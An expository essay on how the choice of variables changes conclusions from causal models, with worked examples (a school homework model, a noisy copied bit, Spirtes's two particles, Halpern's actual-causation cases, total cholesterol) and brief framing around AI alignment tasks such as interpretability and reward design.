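# How the choice of variables changes causal conclusions in AI alignment research

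## Causal models and the variables they start from

A causal model is a mathematical description of which features of a system influence which others, and by how much. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use such models to predict what will happen if someone changes part of a system, and to work out what would have happened if someone had changed it. The features in the model are its variables, which the researcher must choose. Woodward (2015) points out in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that many methods of causal inference give different conclusions about the same system when the researcher uses different variables.

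Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, choose variables in at least four tasks. To interpret a neural network, they pick the variables of a simple algorithm and look for them among the network's activations, the numbers its units compute for a given input. To analyse incentives, they draw a graph of an agent's situation and decide which variables to include as nodes. To design a reward, they decide which features of the world it depends on. To penalise an agent for side effects, they decide which features to count when measuring how much the agent has changed the world.

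### Variables, equations and outside inputs

A variable is a feature of a system that takes one of several values. The values may record whether something happened, as in "vase broken or intact", or they may be quantities such as a temperature. They are mutually exclusive and together cover the possibilities the modeller wants to consider. A single event can be a value of several variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of Susan stealing a bike. This event is one value of the variable "who steals the bike", whose other values include Alex stealing it. It is also one value of "what Susan steals", alongside the canoe, and one value of "what Susan does to the bike", alongside buying it. The modeller therefore has to choose both which event to model and which alternatives to include.

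Judea Pearl's *Structural counterfactuals* (2013) defines a structural causal model as two sets of variables, U and V, and a set of functions, F. The variables in U, called "exogenous", are outside inputs that influence V, but the model contains no mechanism for them. Each variable in V, called "endogenous", has a function in F that gives its value from the other variables in V and the inputs. Once the inputs have values, these functions determine the values of all the variables in V, and a probability distribution over the inputs determines one over all the variables.

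Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, work through a small example about a school. X is the time that a student spends in a remedial after-school programme (they call it "encouragement"), H is the amount of homework the student does, and Y is the student's exam score. All three are in standard deviations from the average, so that 0 means an average student. The equations are:

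- X = U₁
- H = 0.5X + U₂
- Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U₃

U₂ stands for everything besides encouragement that affects how much homework a student does, and U₃ for everything else that affects the score. The example assumes the three inputs are statistically independent.

The causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation. Here the arrows run from X to H, from X to Y and from H to Y. The graph contains less information than the equations because it shows which variables depend on which but not how strongly. An arrow marks a direct cause, where "direct" means only that the influence does not pass through another variable in the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes that a direct cause may stop being direct when a mediating variable is added to the set.

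### Interventions and counterfactuals

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving all the other equations unchanged. The usual notation is do(H = 2), which here sets homework to two standard deviations above average and removes the arrow from X to H.

This differs from observing that H is 2. Assuming normally distributed inputs, students who happen to do that much homework score 1.5 on average, partly because they also tend to have had more encouragement, which raises scores apart from its effect on homework. If the school instead made randomly chosen students do that much homework, their average score would be 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

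An intervention is an operation on a model's equations, so someone has to decide which actions on the real system correspond to which interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a variable that records whether a light bulb is shining. Flipping the switch and removing the bulb could both count as setting that variable to "off".

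Counterfactual questions concern a particular case whose outcome is already known. For example, if a student named Joe has X = 0.5, homework H = 1 and score Y = 1.5, we can ask what he would have scored with twice the homework. Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps.

1. Abduction: use the record to work out the inputs. For Joe, U₁ = 0.5, U₂ = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and U₃ = 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75.
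2. Action: replace the equation for H with H = 2. (This is Pearl's name for the step, though what changes is the model and not the school.)
3. Prediction: solve the altered equations with Joe's own inputs. Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.9.

So Joe would have scored 1.9 instead of 1.5. This is well above the 0.8 for randomly chosen students because the calculation keeps what was inferred from Joe's record in the first step, that he had more encouragement than average and a good deal of the other factors that raise scores. When the record does not determine the inputs, the same steps work with probabilities. The modeller updates the distribution over U on the evidence and gets an expected score or a range of possible scores.

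### What the Markov condition asserts

Researchers seldom know the equations, so they need an assumption that connects statistical patterns in their data to a causal graph. The most widely used is the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once the values of a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is statistically independent of every other variable in the set except its own effects.

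The Markov condition implies no independencies in the school example, because an arrow joins every pair of variables. But suppose that encouragement helped only through homework, so that the term 0.7X vanished from the last equation. The condition would then imply that, among students with the same amount of homework, encouragement gives no further information about the score, which a researcher can check against data. Discovery algorithms usually combine the condition with a converse assumption, faithfulness, which is that the data contain only the independencies the Markov condition implies. The algorithms use both assumptions to infer a class of graphs that contains the true one.

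The Markov condition follows mathematically if the equations contain no loops and the outside inputs are independent. Their independence depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out encouragement, U₁ becomes part of the outside input to both homework and the score, so the two inputs correlate. Applying the condition to homework and score alone would then put the effect of a unit of homework at 0.75, although it is 0.4 in the equation. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* therefore states the condition only for "causally sufficient" sets, which include every direct cause shared by any two of their variables.

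Besides omitting variables, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causal models lists two other ways to choose a poor set. First, the variables can overlap. If A, B and C are independent and causally unrelated, the sums A + B and B + C still correlate because both contain B, although neither sum causes the other. Second, a variable can be too coarse. If Z causes both X and Y, but the modeller records only whether Z is high or low, X will usually still carry some information about Y that this record leaves out.

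The condition is therefore an assumption about a system as described in certain variables. The other parts of the causal framework also take a set of variables as given. Pearl's definition begins with the sets U and V. Theorems about what can be inferred from data begin with a set of variables and a probability distribution over it. Spirtes observes that the algorithms that infer graphs from data do not generally address which variables to use. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, tells students that arguing convincingly for the variables they have included and omitted is an important job for practitioners, "if not the most important".

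### A different problem with a similar name

Spirtes calls this the problem of variable selection, but statisticians commonly use that phrase for a different problem, choosing which measured covariates to adjust for. An analyst estimating the effect of homework from school records, for example, has to decide which other differences between students to hold fixed in the comparison. When the graph is known, Pearl's back-door criterion can be used to check whether a set of covariates is sufficient. Roughly, a set is sufficient if it contains no effects of the presumed cause and blocks every path between cause and outcome that ends in an arrow into the cause. Here, encouragement alone is sufficient. Regressing score on homework alone gives a coefficient of 0.75, and adding encouragement lowers it to 0.4, the value in the equation.

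All of this takes the graph, and therefore its variables, as given. A poor choice of covariates gives a wrong estimate of a quantity the model already defines, whereas a different set of variables can change which quantities there are to estimate.

### Four ways to change a set of variables

Adding or dropping a variable is the simplest change. Substituting homework's equation into the one for the score removes homework from the school model and leaves Y = 0.9X + (0.4U₂ + U₃). Encouragement now has a single arrow to the score, with a coefficient of 0.9, which is the old direct effect of 0.7 plus the 0.2 that used to run through homework. Every question about encouragement and scores still has the same answer, but the model can no longer be used to answer questions about homework. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) shows more generally that if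 the part being removed gives a unique output for any input, removing it preserves all the interventional and counterfactual answers about the remaining variables.

A modeller can also keep a variable and merge or split its values, for instance by recording homework only as "above average" or "below average", or by splitting "broken" into "cracked" and "shattered". Merging values is a form of coarse-graining, which drops detail. So is merging many variables into a few aggregates, as when physicists describe the roughly 10²² particles in a litre of gas by temperature and pressure. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build an important class of simplified models by dropping variables, grouping variables and merging values. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) singles out as particularly useful for AI models the simplest arrangement, in which each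 coarse variable summarises its own separate group of fine ones.

Recombining variables into new coordinates need not lose information. Spirtes's illustration replaces a person's height and weight with height plus weight and height minus weight. Anyone who knows the new pair can recover the old one, but a change to weight alone alters both the sum and the difference. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general. Such changes of coordinates are common in work on neural networks, where researchers suspect that a concept is spread over overlapping sets of neurons. Sorting the neurons into separate groups would not isolate such a concept, so Geiger and colleagues allow a change of coordinates before merging variables.

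Lastly, a variable can move between the model and its outside inputs. If the modeller keeps homework in the equation for the exam score but deletes the equation for homework itself, homework becomes an outside input like U₃. Raising encouragement by one unit then raises the score by 0.7, because encouragement no longer affects homework. The score would rise by 0.9 if homework had its own equation or if the modeller had removed it by substitution, so making a variable an outside input is different from substituting it out. A modeller can also move a variable in the other direction, so that the model explains what used to be a background condition. The encyclopedia's model of a gas grill has variables for the knob, the igniter and the flame, and assumes there is enough oxygen. Someone studying why grills burn poorly in a closed shed would have to add a variable for oxygen, with an equation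 for how the fire uses it up.

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl write that the modeller must decide which variables to reason about and which to leave in the background, and that two closely related models can differ on whether one event caused another. They regard this as "a feature of our model, not a bug", because they think the argument should be about which model better represents the aspects of the world people want to reason about, as it already is in court.

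## When a change of variables reverses a causal verdict

Suppose three features of a system are linked so that any two of them determine the third. Then changing one of them, A, also changes at least one of the other two. Which one changes depends on the modeller's choice of variables, because an intervention on one variable leaves the mechanisms of the other variables in the set as they were, and features outside the set have to adjust. Two modellers who choose different variables can therefore mean different actions by "changing A and nothing else".

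Under James Woodward's definition, which Eberhardt quotes in a paper on direct causes, X is a direct cause of Z with respect to a set of variables if some possible intervention on X changes Z, or its probability distribution, while further interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. Changing the set therefore changes what is held fixed. In the school example, encouragement directly raises the exam score by 0.7 per unit if homework is in the set and by 0.9 if it is not. Only the size of the effect changes in that example, but other changes of variables can mean that a cause no longer counts as one, or can swap cause and effect.

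### A noisy copy

Let A be a bit that someone sends, which is 1 with probability 0.3, and let B be the bit that arrives. B is a copy of A with a 10% chance of error, whatever A is. Let D record whether the two differ, with 1 for "differ" and 0 for "match". There are four possible cases:

| A (sent) | B (received) | D (differ) | Probability when A is 1 30% of the time | Probability when A is 1 50% of the time |
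|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

If the variables are A and B, B equals 1 with probability 0.9 when A is set to 1 and 0.1 when A is set to 0. The effect of A on B is the difference, 0.8. Setting B has no effect on A, which still equals 1 with probability 0.3.

If the variables are A and D, setting A has no effect on D. D is 1 with probability 0.1 whatever value A is set to, so the graph has no arrows. This model contains as much information as the one with A and B, since anyone who knows A and D can work out B. But A is a cause only in the model with A and B. So far the two models don't contradict each other, because one describes the effect of setting A on B and the other describes its effect on D.

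The levers are now B and D, meaning that these variables get their values from outside the model and a user can set them separately. They determine A, which equals B when D is 0 and the opposite of B when D is 1. Setting B does not change D, so A is 1 with probability 0.9 when B is set to 1 and with probability 0.1 when B is set to 0. B therefore has an effect of 0.8 on A, although it had none in the model with A and B. Cause and effect have switched places, even though the table of observed cases is the same.

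The two models still make the same predictions about any fully described action. Suppose an engineer overwrites the received bit. In the model with A and B, this is an intervention on B. In the model with B and D, it changes both variables, because a new received bit also changes whether the two bits match. Both models predict that the sent bit stays the same. To intervene on B alone in the second model, the engineer would have to change the received and sent bits together. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, treat this matching of actions to interventions as what connects a model's predictions to the real world.

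When A is 1 with probability 0.3, observed data give some indication of which levers are the right ones. A and D are independent, since the error rate is 10% for both values of A. B and D are dependent, since the bits differ in about 21% of the cases where B is 1 (0.07 out of 0.34) and in about 5% of the cases where B is 0 (0.03 out of 0.66). Someone who expects separate levers to be statistically independent will therefore prefer A and D, and some methods for inferring causal order rely on this kind of asymmetry.

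When A is 1 with probability 0.5, the asymmetry disappears. The bits now differ in 10% of cases whether B is 0 or 1, and swapping A and B leaves every probability in the last column unchanged, so no amount of observation could favour either description. When the probability is near 0.5, the asymmetry is small and takes a lot of data to detect. At 0.45, for example, the bits differ in about 12% of the cases where B is 1 and 8% of those where B is 0.

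### Spirtes's two particles

Spirtes gives an example with continuous quantities, the positions P₁ and P₂ of two particles on a line. Each particle stays where it is unless something outside the system moves it. Across a large population of pairs, the starting positions are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Moving the first particle has no effect on the second.

Spirtes re-describes the system with two new variables, C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. (This D is unrelated to the D in the noisy copy.) The change loses no information, because P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3. The new equations also have the same form as the old ones. C and D each keep their value from one moment to the next, and changing one does not affect the other.

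But the interventions are different. Suppose the particles are at 2 and 3, so that C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second at 3 is local in the positions, but it changes both new variables, giving C = 3 and D = 6. Setting C to 4 and leaving D at 8 is local in the new variables, but it moves both particles, to 0 and 4. Both interventions move the first particle to 0, but only the one on C moves the second.

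In a further example, changing the variables also changes the shape of the graph. X affects Y through the equation Y = 3X plus an outside input, and Y does not affect X. Spirtes again replaces the pair with 2X + Y and X + 2Y. Once the system has settled, each new variable depends on the other, so the new graph has a loop and the influence no longer runs only one way.

The particles' new variables, C and D, have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause. The positions are not a common cause, because C and D describe the same facts about the same moment in different terms. The correlation breaks the usual form of the causal Markov condition, but this need not mean that the variables are wrong. Spirtes shows that a modeller can restore a version of the condition by drawing a double-headed arrow between correlated inputs.

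Other re-descriptions have no such correlation. For example, the sum P₁ + P₂ and the difference P₁ − P₂ are independent, because both positions are normally distributed with the same variance. This pair is the particles' counterpart to the noisy copy at 0.5. Spirtes notes that any linear system with normally distributed variables has infinitely many re-descriptions that satisfy the original condition.

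One argument for treating the positions as the right variables is that the particles are in different places. Changing C without changing D would mean moving both at the same instant, and no signal could travel between them fast enough to coordinate this reliably. Spirtes accepts that this might settle the matter for particles but gives two reasons why it does not help in general. First, predictions about an intervention do not depend on anyone being able to produce it reliably or on purpose, and people seldom know in advance which variable a new law, drug or therapy will change. Second, many variables that scientists study, such as a country's GDP and its inflation rate, are not in separate places. The argument from location also relies on knowledge of physics that is not in the causal model, and a researcher with unfamiliar variables may have no comparable knowledge.

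### Can interventions or simplicity pick out one description?

Eberhardt's extension of Spirtes's result to linear models also covers models with feedback that settle into an equilibrium. He limits the result to models whose outside inputs stay constant while the system settles, and does not know whether it holds when the inputs are redrawn at every step. The title of his paper refers to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Similarly, C and D look like artificial mixtures of the positions, but someone who started with C and D would see the positions as mixtures of them.

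He then asks whether interventions could help to choose between sets of variables, assuming for the sake of argument that the system reaches an equilibrium after each one. The particle example shows why the results need not identify the variables. An experimenter who moves the particles in every possible way can describe all the results in terms of C and D, and the actions that change C but not D will have exactly the effects that the model in C and D predicts. Experiments show what each action does, but they identify the variables only if the experimenter already knows which actions count as changing one variable alone.

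The other candidate he considers is a preference for simpler causal systems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* supports this idea, arguing that when two models make the same predictions about ordinary data, there is reason to favour the one that describes the data in fewer bits, even before anyone intervenes.

Choosing the simpler description works for the noisy copy when A is 1 with probability 0.3. The description in A and D needs two numbers, 0.3 and 0.1, while the one in B and D needs three because B and D are correlated. Simplicity also favours the one-way graph over the loop. But when the probability is 0.5, both descriptions of the noisy copy need two numbers, and the particles' sum and difference are as simple a pair as their positions. Simplicity can therefore narrow the choice but not always settle it. Even when it does, the available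 actions may not change the simpler variables one at a time.

### Hall's example and Halpern's answer

Courts and accident investigators ask a narrower question, whether one event caused another in a particular case. The philosopher Ned Hall devised an example to show that a bad choice of variables gives unreasonable answers to such questions. Halpern (2016) discusses a simplified version in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* and adds a story about an opinion poll.

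Alice asks Betty which party she prefers, and David asks Edward. A clerk records Betty's preference from Alice's report and Edward's from David's. Alice and David both report "Democrat". If the variables are the two reports and the two records, David's report is a cause of Edward's record but not of Betty's.

We can replace Alice's report with a variable for whether it agrees with David's, much as we replaced B with D in the noisy copy. Betty's record is then the same as David's report if the two reports agree, and the opposite if they do not. This equation gives the right record in every case. But if David had reported "Republican" and the agreement had stayed as it was, Betty's record would have been "Republican" too. With these variables, David's report is a cause of Betty's record.

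Hall calls this result "plainly silly", and thinks that insisting causal claims are always relative to a model does not make it less silly. Halpern agrees that it is silly if Alice actually talked to Betty. But he describes another situation that the second model fits, in which nobody talks to Betty and Xavier talks to Carol, who knows only that Betty and Edward prefer the same party. The clerk combines this with David's report and works out that Betty prefers the Democrats. In this situation, it is reasonable to call David's report a cause of Betty's record.

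This answer makes the reversal much less arbitrary. The two models describe different ways of running a poll, and they differ on what would have stayed the same if David had reported something else. But the reports and records that appear in both models have the same values in each, so the modeller has to learn from another source how the clerk arrived at Betty's record.

### Adding variables can change the verdict too

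Adding new variables can change the verdict about what caused a single event, even when all the old variables are kept, because of how a cause is defined.

The simplest test of whether an event caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without the event. This test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Her throw was clearly a cause, even though Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

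Halpern and Pearl's definition in *Causes and Explanations* handles this by allowing the test to change other variables as well. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and three further conditions hold:

- There is some contingency, a setting of other variables that may differ from what really happened, in which the outcome depends on the event.
- In that contingency, the outcome still occurs as long as the event does, even if variables on the path between them return to their actual values.
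- The cause includes nothing superfluous.

Halpern's paper uses a later version of the definition with a stricter second condition. If the only variables are the two throws and the shattering, both throws count as causes, since each would have mattered if the other person had not thrown. To separate them, Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's throw would have shattered the bottle only by his rock hitting it. His rock did not actually hit the intact bottle, and resetting that variable to its actual value in that scenario leaves the bottle whole. So his throw fails the second condition and is no longer a cause.

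Which variables to add depends on the mechanism. In an example from Wolfgang Spohn, a switch determines which of two batteries can light a bulb. Both batteries are connected, and the switch is set to the right-hand one. Without further variables, the definition also counts the left-hand battery as a cause, because it would have mattered if the switch had been set to the left. Once a variable is added for each of the two routes by which the bulb can light, the left-hand battery no longer counts as a cause. Halpern then describes a different mechanism that obeys exactly the same equation but in which the left-hand battery is a cause, so the equation between the original variables is not enough to determine whether it is one.

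### Halpern's stability theorems

Adding a variable that gives Billy's throw a new way to break the bottle can reverse a verdict, but it also changes the story. Halpern therefore considers "conservative" extensions, which keep the same outside inputs. In these extensions, each original variable takes the same value as before for any setting of the other original variables. He proves that conservative extensions preserve every counterfactual verdict about the original variables. They can still change whether one event was an actual cause of another.

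Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, which nobody has poisoned, and the person survives. The table adds variables one at a time, each conservatively.

| Variable added | When the person would die | Is the antidote a cause of survival? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never, in this situation | No |
| Whether assassin 1 adds poison | If assassin 1 adds poison and there is no antidote | Yes |
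| Whether the antidote neutralises poison 1 | If assassin 1 adds poison and nothing neutralises it | No |
| Whether assassin 2 adds poison | As above, or if assassin 2 adds poison and there is no antidote | Yes |
| Whether the antidote neutralises poison 2 | If either assassin adds poison and nothing neutralises it | No |

Each potential assassin adds a contingency in which the antidote would have saved the person. Each neutralisation variable then rules out that contingency, because no neutralisation actually took place. Halpern proves, using abstract variables, that such a sequence can go on forever, with the verdict switching at every step. Michael Strevens and Eberhardt had already shown that adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause under Woodward's definitions.

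Halpern calls the theorem "somewhat disconcerting" but does not think it is a problem in practice, because the switches back to "yes" depend on abnormal contingencies. He ranks possible situations by how normal they are and allows a contingency to count only if the resulting situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. He also requires that any situation in which a new variable departs from the value its equation gives must fail that test. If the extension is also conservative, adding variables cannot turn a single event that was not a cause into one, though it can still turn a "yes" into a "no".

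The result is a little weaker for combinations of events. In Halpern's example, two scanners record a vote. At first, one scanner's record is a cause by itself, so the pair of records is not a cause because it includes something superfluous. Adding a variable stops the single record from being a cause and makes the pair a cause. Adding another variable stops the pair from being a cause. The verdict on the pair therefore goes from no to yes to no, but it cannot then return to yes.

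This stability requires a condition that Halpern calls "quite a strong one". The ranking of situations generally does not depend on the particular case, so the condition in effect treats the new variables' actual values as normal. Halpern's own examples often need contingencies that differ from what happened, such as neither Suzy nor Billy throwing. For the assassins, he suggests adding a third value, "not present", which is the normal one. He argues that the condition is often reasonable because variables that nobody mentions usually have their expected values. It is harder to defend when the newly discovered variable had an unusual value, or where poisoning is common. In those cases the modeller's judgement of what is normal can decide the verdict.

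### When a verdict can and cannot reverse

*Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers, 2020) proposes a strict standard for comparing models that share only some of their variables. Two models are equivalent if they agree on which values of the shared variables influence which others, and on which values are enough to bring about others. The number of steps or paths does not matter, because a modeller can always insert another variable along an arrow. A model in which C determines E is therefore equivalent, as far as C and E are concerned, to one in which C determines D and D determines E.

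A causal verdict can reverse if:

- the new variables mix the old ones, so that leaving the other variables alone means a different action;
- the claim is about a direct cause, and the re-description adds or removes a variable in between;
- the claim is about what caused a single event, and an added variable supplies a new contingency or shows that a mechanism did not operate;
- the added variables change how the old ones respond to each other.

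A causal verdict cannot reverse if:

- the modeller only converts each variable separately by a one-to-one rule, such as inches to feet;
- the claim describes an action in full, including what happens to every variable, and the re-description loses no information;
- it is a counterfactual verdict about the original variables, and the extension is conservative;
- the claim is that one shared variable influences another, directly or indirectly, and the models are equivalent by Beckers's standard;
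- the claim is that a single event was not a cause, the extension is conservative, and the new variables meet Halpern's normality condition.

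## Checking that an intervention on a variable is well defined

A claim that describes an action in full is safe from a lossless change of variables, but most causal claims do not describe one. They say what would happen if someone set a variable, such as a patient's cholesterol or a language model's honesty, and leave open how. Such a claim has a definite meaning only if every way of setting the variable has the same effect, or if the claim says which ways count. A researcher can check this in three steps:

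1. List the actions that would count as setting the variable to the value in question.
2. Ask whether all these actions have the same effect on the outcome of interest.
3. If they do not, split the variable, replace it, or limit the claim to some of the actions.

### Total cholesterol

The standard example comes from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* by Spirtes and Scheines. In their simplified version, blood contains LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. Each is either low or high. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is medium when exactly one is high.

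| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Suppose a doctor wants to know what would happen if a patient's total cholesterol were set to medium. There are two ways to do this, one giving a 10% chance of heart disease and the other 80%. The rate in the whole population is about 48%, so the same intervention could protect or harm the patient. In observational data, about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, because most of them have high LDL, but this figure is wrong for both ways of setting the total.

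Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomised trial would not show that its result depended on the drug used. If the drug works by raising HDL, the result is 10%, and if it works by raising LDL, 80%. They think a researcher could reasonably report the whole range, answer "can't tell", or put probabilities on the two ways of reaching a medium total. Giving one number without a warning is misleading.

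In their second example, the chance of heart disease is 10% for a low total, 30% for a medium one and 80% for a high one, regardless of how the total comes about. Setting the total to medium now has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL, so the effect of setting the total to medium on that disease is still indefinite. A variable can therefore pass the check for one outcome and fail it for another. The forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* also makes this point about cholesterol.

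### Detecting such a variable from data

The check is easy for someone who knows about LDL and HDL. A researcher who has measured only total cholesterol needs another way to tell whether an intervention on it is well defined, and the usual discovery algorithms can make this harder. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, consider a dataset with total cholesterol, a disease caused by HDL (disease 1) and a disease caused by LDL (disease 2).

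The two diseases are independent in the population. With Spirtes and Scheines's numbers, half of the people with disease 1 have disease 2, and so do half of those without disease 1. Among people with medium total cholesterol, however, 49% of those with disease 1 have disease 2, compared with 78% of those without disease 1. This is because disease 1 is a sign of high HDL, and someone with high HDL and a medium total must have low LDL.

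When two variables are independent but become dependent once a third is held fixed, discovery algorithms infer that the third is an effect of both. Here they would draw arrows from the two diseases to total cholesterol and conclude that changing it affects neither disease. But raising the total by raising HDL increases the chance of disease 1 from 20% to 90%.

To avoid this mistake, Casini and colleagues look at the outside inputs to the variables, which they call shocks. Total cholesterol has no shock of its own because it is the sum of HDL and LDL, whereas an effect of the two diseases would normally have one, since other things would influence it too. The shock to HDL reaches the total and disease 1, the shock to LDL reaches the total and disease 2, and each disease also has a shock that reaches nothing else in the dataset. They prove that the misleading pattern of dependence and the missing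 shock are together enough to show that the total is ill-defined in this set of variables.

Independent component analysis, a statistical method, can estimate which shocks reach which variables if the shocks are not normally distributed. The proof also assumes that the shocks are independent and additive, that the graph has no loops, and that the Markov and faithfulness conditions hold for the ordinary variables. The total must be an exact function of its parts. Either measurement error or a third kind of cholesterol that affected nothing else in the dataset would give the total its own shock, and the test would then miss the problem.

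The test also needs a measured effect of each part. If the dataset in Casini and colleagues' example contains dairy consumption (which raises only LDL) instead of disease 2, the method can rule out dairy consumption but not total cholesterol or disease 1. They work with hypothetical graphs and do not try the method on real data.

### Rules for the whole set

Once researchers know about LDL and HDL, they should use them instead of total cholesterol. Adding them to a model that still contains the total would create a new problem, because nobody can set LDL and HDL to low and the total to high.

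Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, state the general rule that the values of different variables must not be logically related. In their example, one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says "hello" loudly. A model with both variables allows a meaningless intervention in which she says "hello" loudly without saying "hello".

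The values of a single variable must exclude each other. In the story about Suzy and Billy, a variable for whose rock hits the bottle, with the values "Suzy's" and "Billy's", breaks this rule because both rocks could hit. It also has no value for the case where neither hits. If we used this variable, we would not find that Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle shattering.

How to apply these rules is not always obvious. Suppose an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right one, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Variables for "the train is on the left track" and "the train is on the right track" are not independent, since the train can't be on both. Halpern and Hitchcock recommend variables for whether each track is blocked. If the switch is the only variable besides the arrival, throwing the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival. Adding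 a variable for whether the right track is blocked makes throwing the switch a cause under their basic definition, although requiring contingencies to be normal can reverse this result.

Woodward gives further criteria. He judges variables by how well they serve causal explanation, and most of his criteria concern how the variables relate to each other. Other things being equal, he prefers variables that:

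- have unambiguous effects on the other variables when someone intervenes on them;
- can take any of their values in combination with any values of the others;
- people can actually measure and manipulate;
- stand in causal relations that stay stable when background conditions change;
- give a sparse graph, with few arrows.

Total cholesterol fails the first of these criteria when the outcome is heart disease. But the first two criteria do not rule out describing Spirtes's two particles by two mixtures of their positions. The mixtures can take any pair of values, and each pair corresponds to exactly one pair of positions, so setting one mixture and leaving the other alone has one meaning and one result. The check can detect variables that leave out detail that matters to the outcome, but not variables that mix others without losing information. A modeller needs another reason to prefer the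 positions, such as Woodward's third criterion and the fact that people can push one particle at a time.

### When to keep an imperfect variable

If researchers replaced every variable that left out some relevant detail, few variables in medicine or social science would survive. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, therefore proposes a more tolerant standard. An intervention on X is well defined for a study of X's effect on Y if:

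- the effect is sufficiently definite under ideal interventions that we can conceive of, even if nobody can carry them out; and
- the researchers, with the resources they have, can work out the effect from the intervention available to them, directly or indirectly.

An ideal intervention on X overrides X's other causes, affects Y only through X, and is independent of Y's other causes. Dong describes three ways an intervention can be, or appear to be, ill-defined, which call for different responses.

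In the first case, X is heterogeneous, like total cholesterol. Dong would split such a variable only if the ambiguity outweighs the advantages of a coarse variable, which is often easier to measure and applies more widely. Heterogeneity can also come from the context. Two habitats with the same biodiversity can differ in stability because their species interact differently. An ecologist can still treat biodiversity as a cause of stability by comparing habitats with similar interactions.

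Second, people may disagree about what X is. Dong's example is race. People disagree about whether a person's race depends by definition on their ancestors' race, in which case intervening on one must also mean intervening on the other. More data would not settle the disagreement, and Dong thinks researchers should by default avoid using race as a cause. A simplified definition would remove the ambiguity, but it might no longer describe what researchers wanted to study.

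Third, the action may affect Y by a route that does not go through X. Dong calls such actions "ham-handed". The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman compare reducing obesity through exercise with reducing it through diet. They argue that mortality would be lower with exercise, conclude that interventions on obesity are not well defined, and suggest that policy studies should focus on behaviour instead. Dong replies that the difference might arise because exercise also prolongs life in other ways. If so, obesity itself could still have a definite effect, and researchers could estimate it by subtracting the effect that exercise has by other routes. Dong leaves it to physiologists to determine whether obesity has a definite effect, since that depends on how body fat causes disease.

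Hernán and Taubman treat consistency, the claim that different ways of setting a variable to the same value give the same outcome, as an assumption that can fail. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl argues that consistency is a theorem of the logic of counterfactuals. By this theorem, a patient who happened to take a treatment and recovered would also have recovered if an ideal experiment had assigned it. Dong reads Pearl as saying that trials of obesity disagree because real actions are imperfect versions of the ideal intervention. Dong largely agrees but thinks Pearl underestimates the difficulty of variables such as race, where it is unclear what the ideal intervention would be.

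The statistician Paul Holland takes the opposite extreme and accepts only variables that could in principle be treatments in an experiment. This excludes race and every other attribute of a person or thing. Dong considers this too strict, because scientists routinely and successfully study the effects of attributes such as mass and chemical composition.

### Is any set of variables privileged?

Halpern and Hitchcock write that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables." They regard the choice as partly subjective, though open to rational criticism. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct.

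Woodward thinks that researchers can choose the goal of an inquiry, but that once the goal is causal explanation, which variables serve it well is an objective matter. Dong puts more weight on the particular study, including its aims and the available data, and would rather ask whether to use X as a cause in this study than whether X is a cause.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, doubts that the interventionist theory in Woodward's 2003 book effectively constrains the choice of variables. Many people feel that a psychological or economic explanation is sometimes better than a more detailed one, and some philosophers had claimed that Woodward's theory could explain why. Franklin-Hall argues that, without such constraints, the theory either gives no reason to choose the high-level explanation or consistently supports explanations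 that are too high-level. Woodward's later criteria supply some constraints, but these can conflict. For example, total cholesterol gives a sparser graph than LDL and HDL but has less definite effects.

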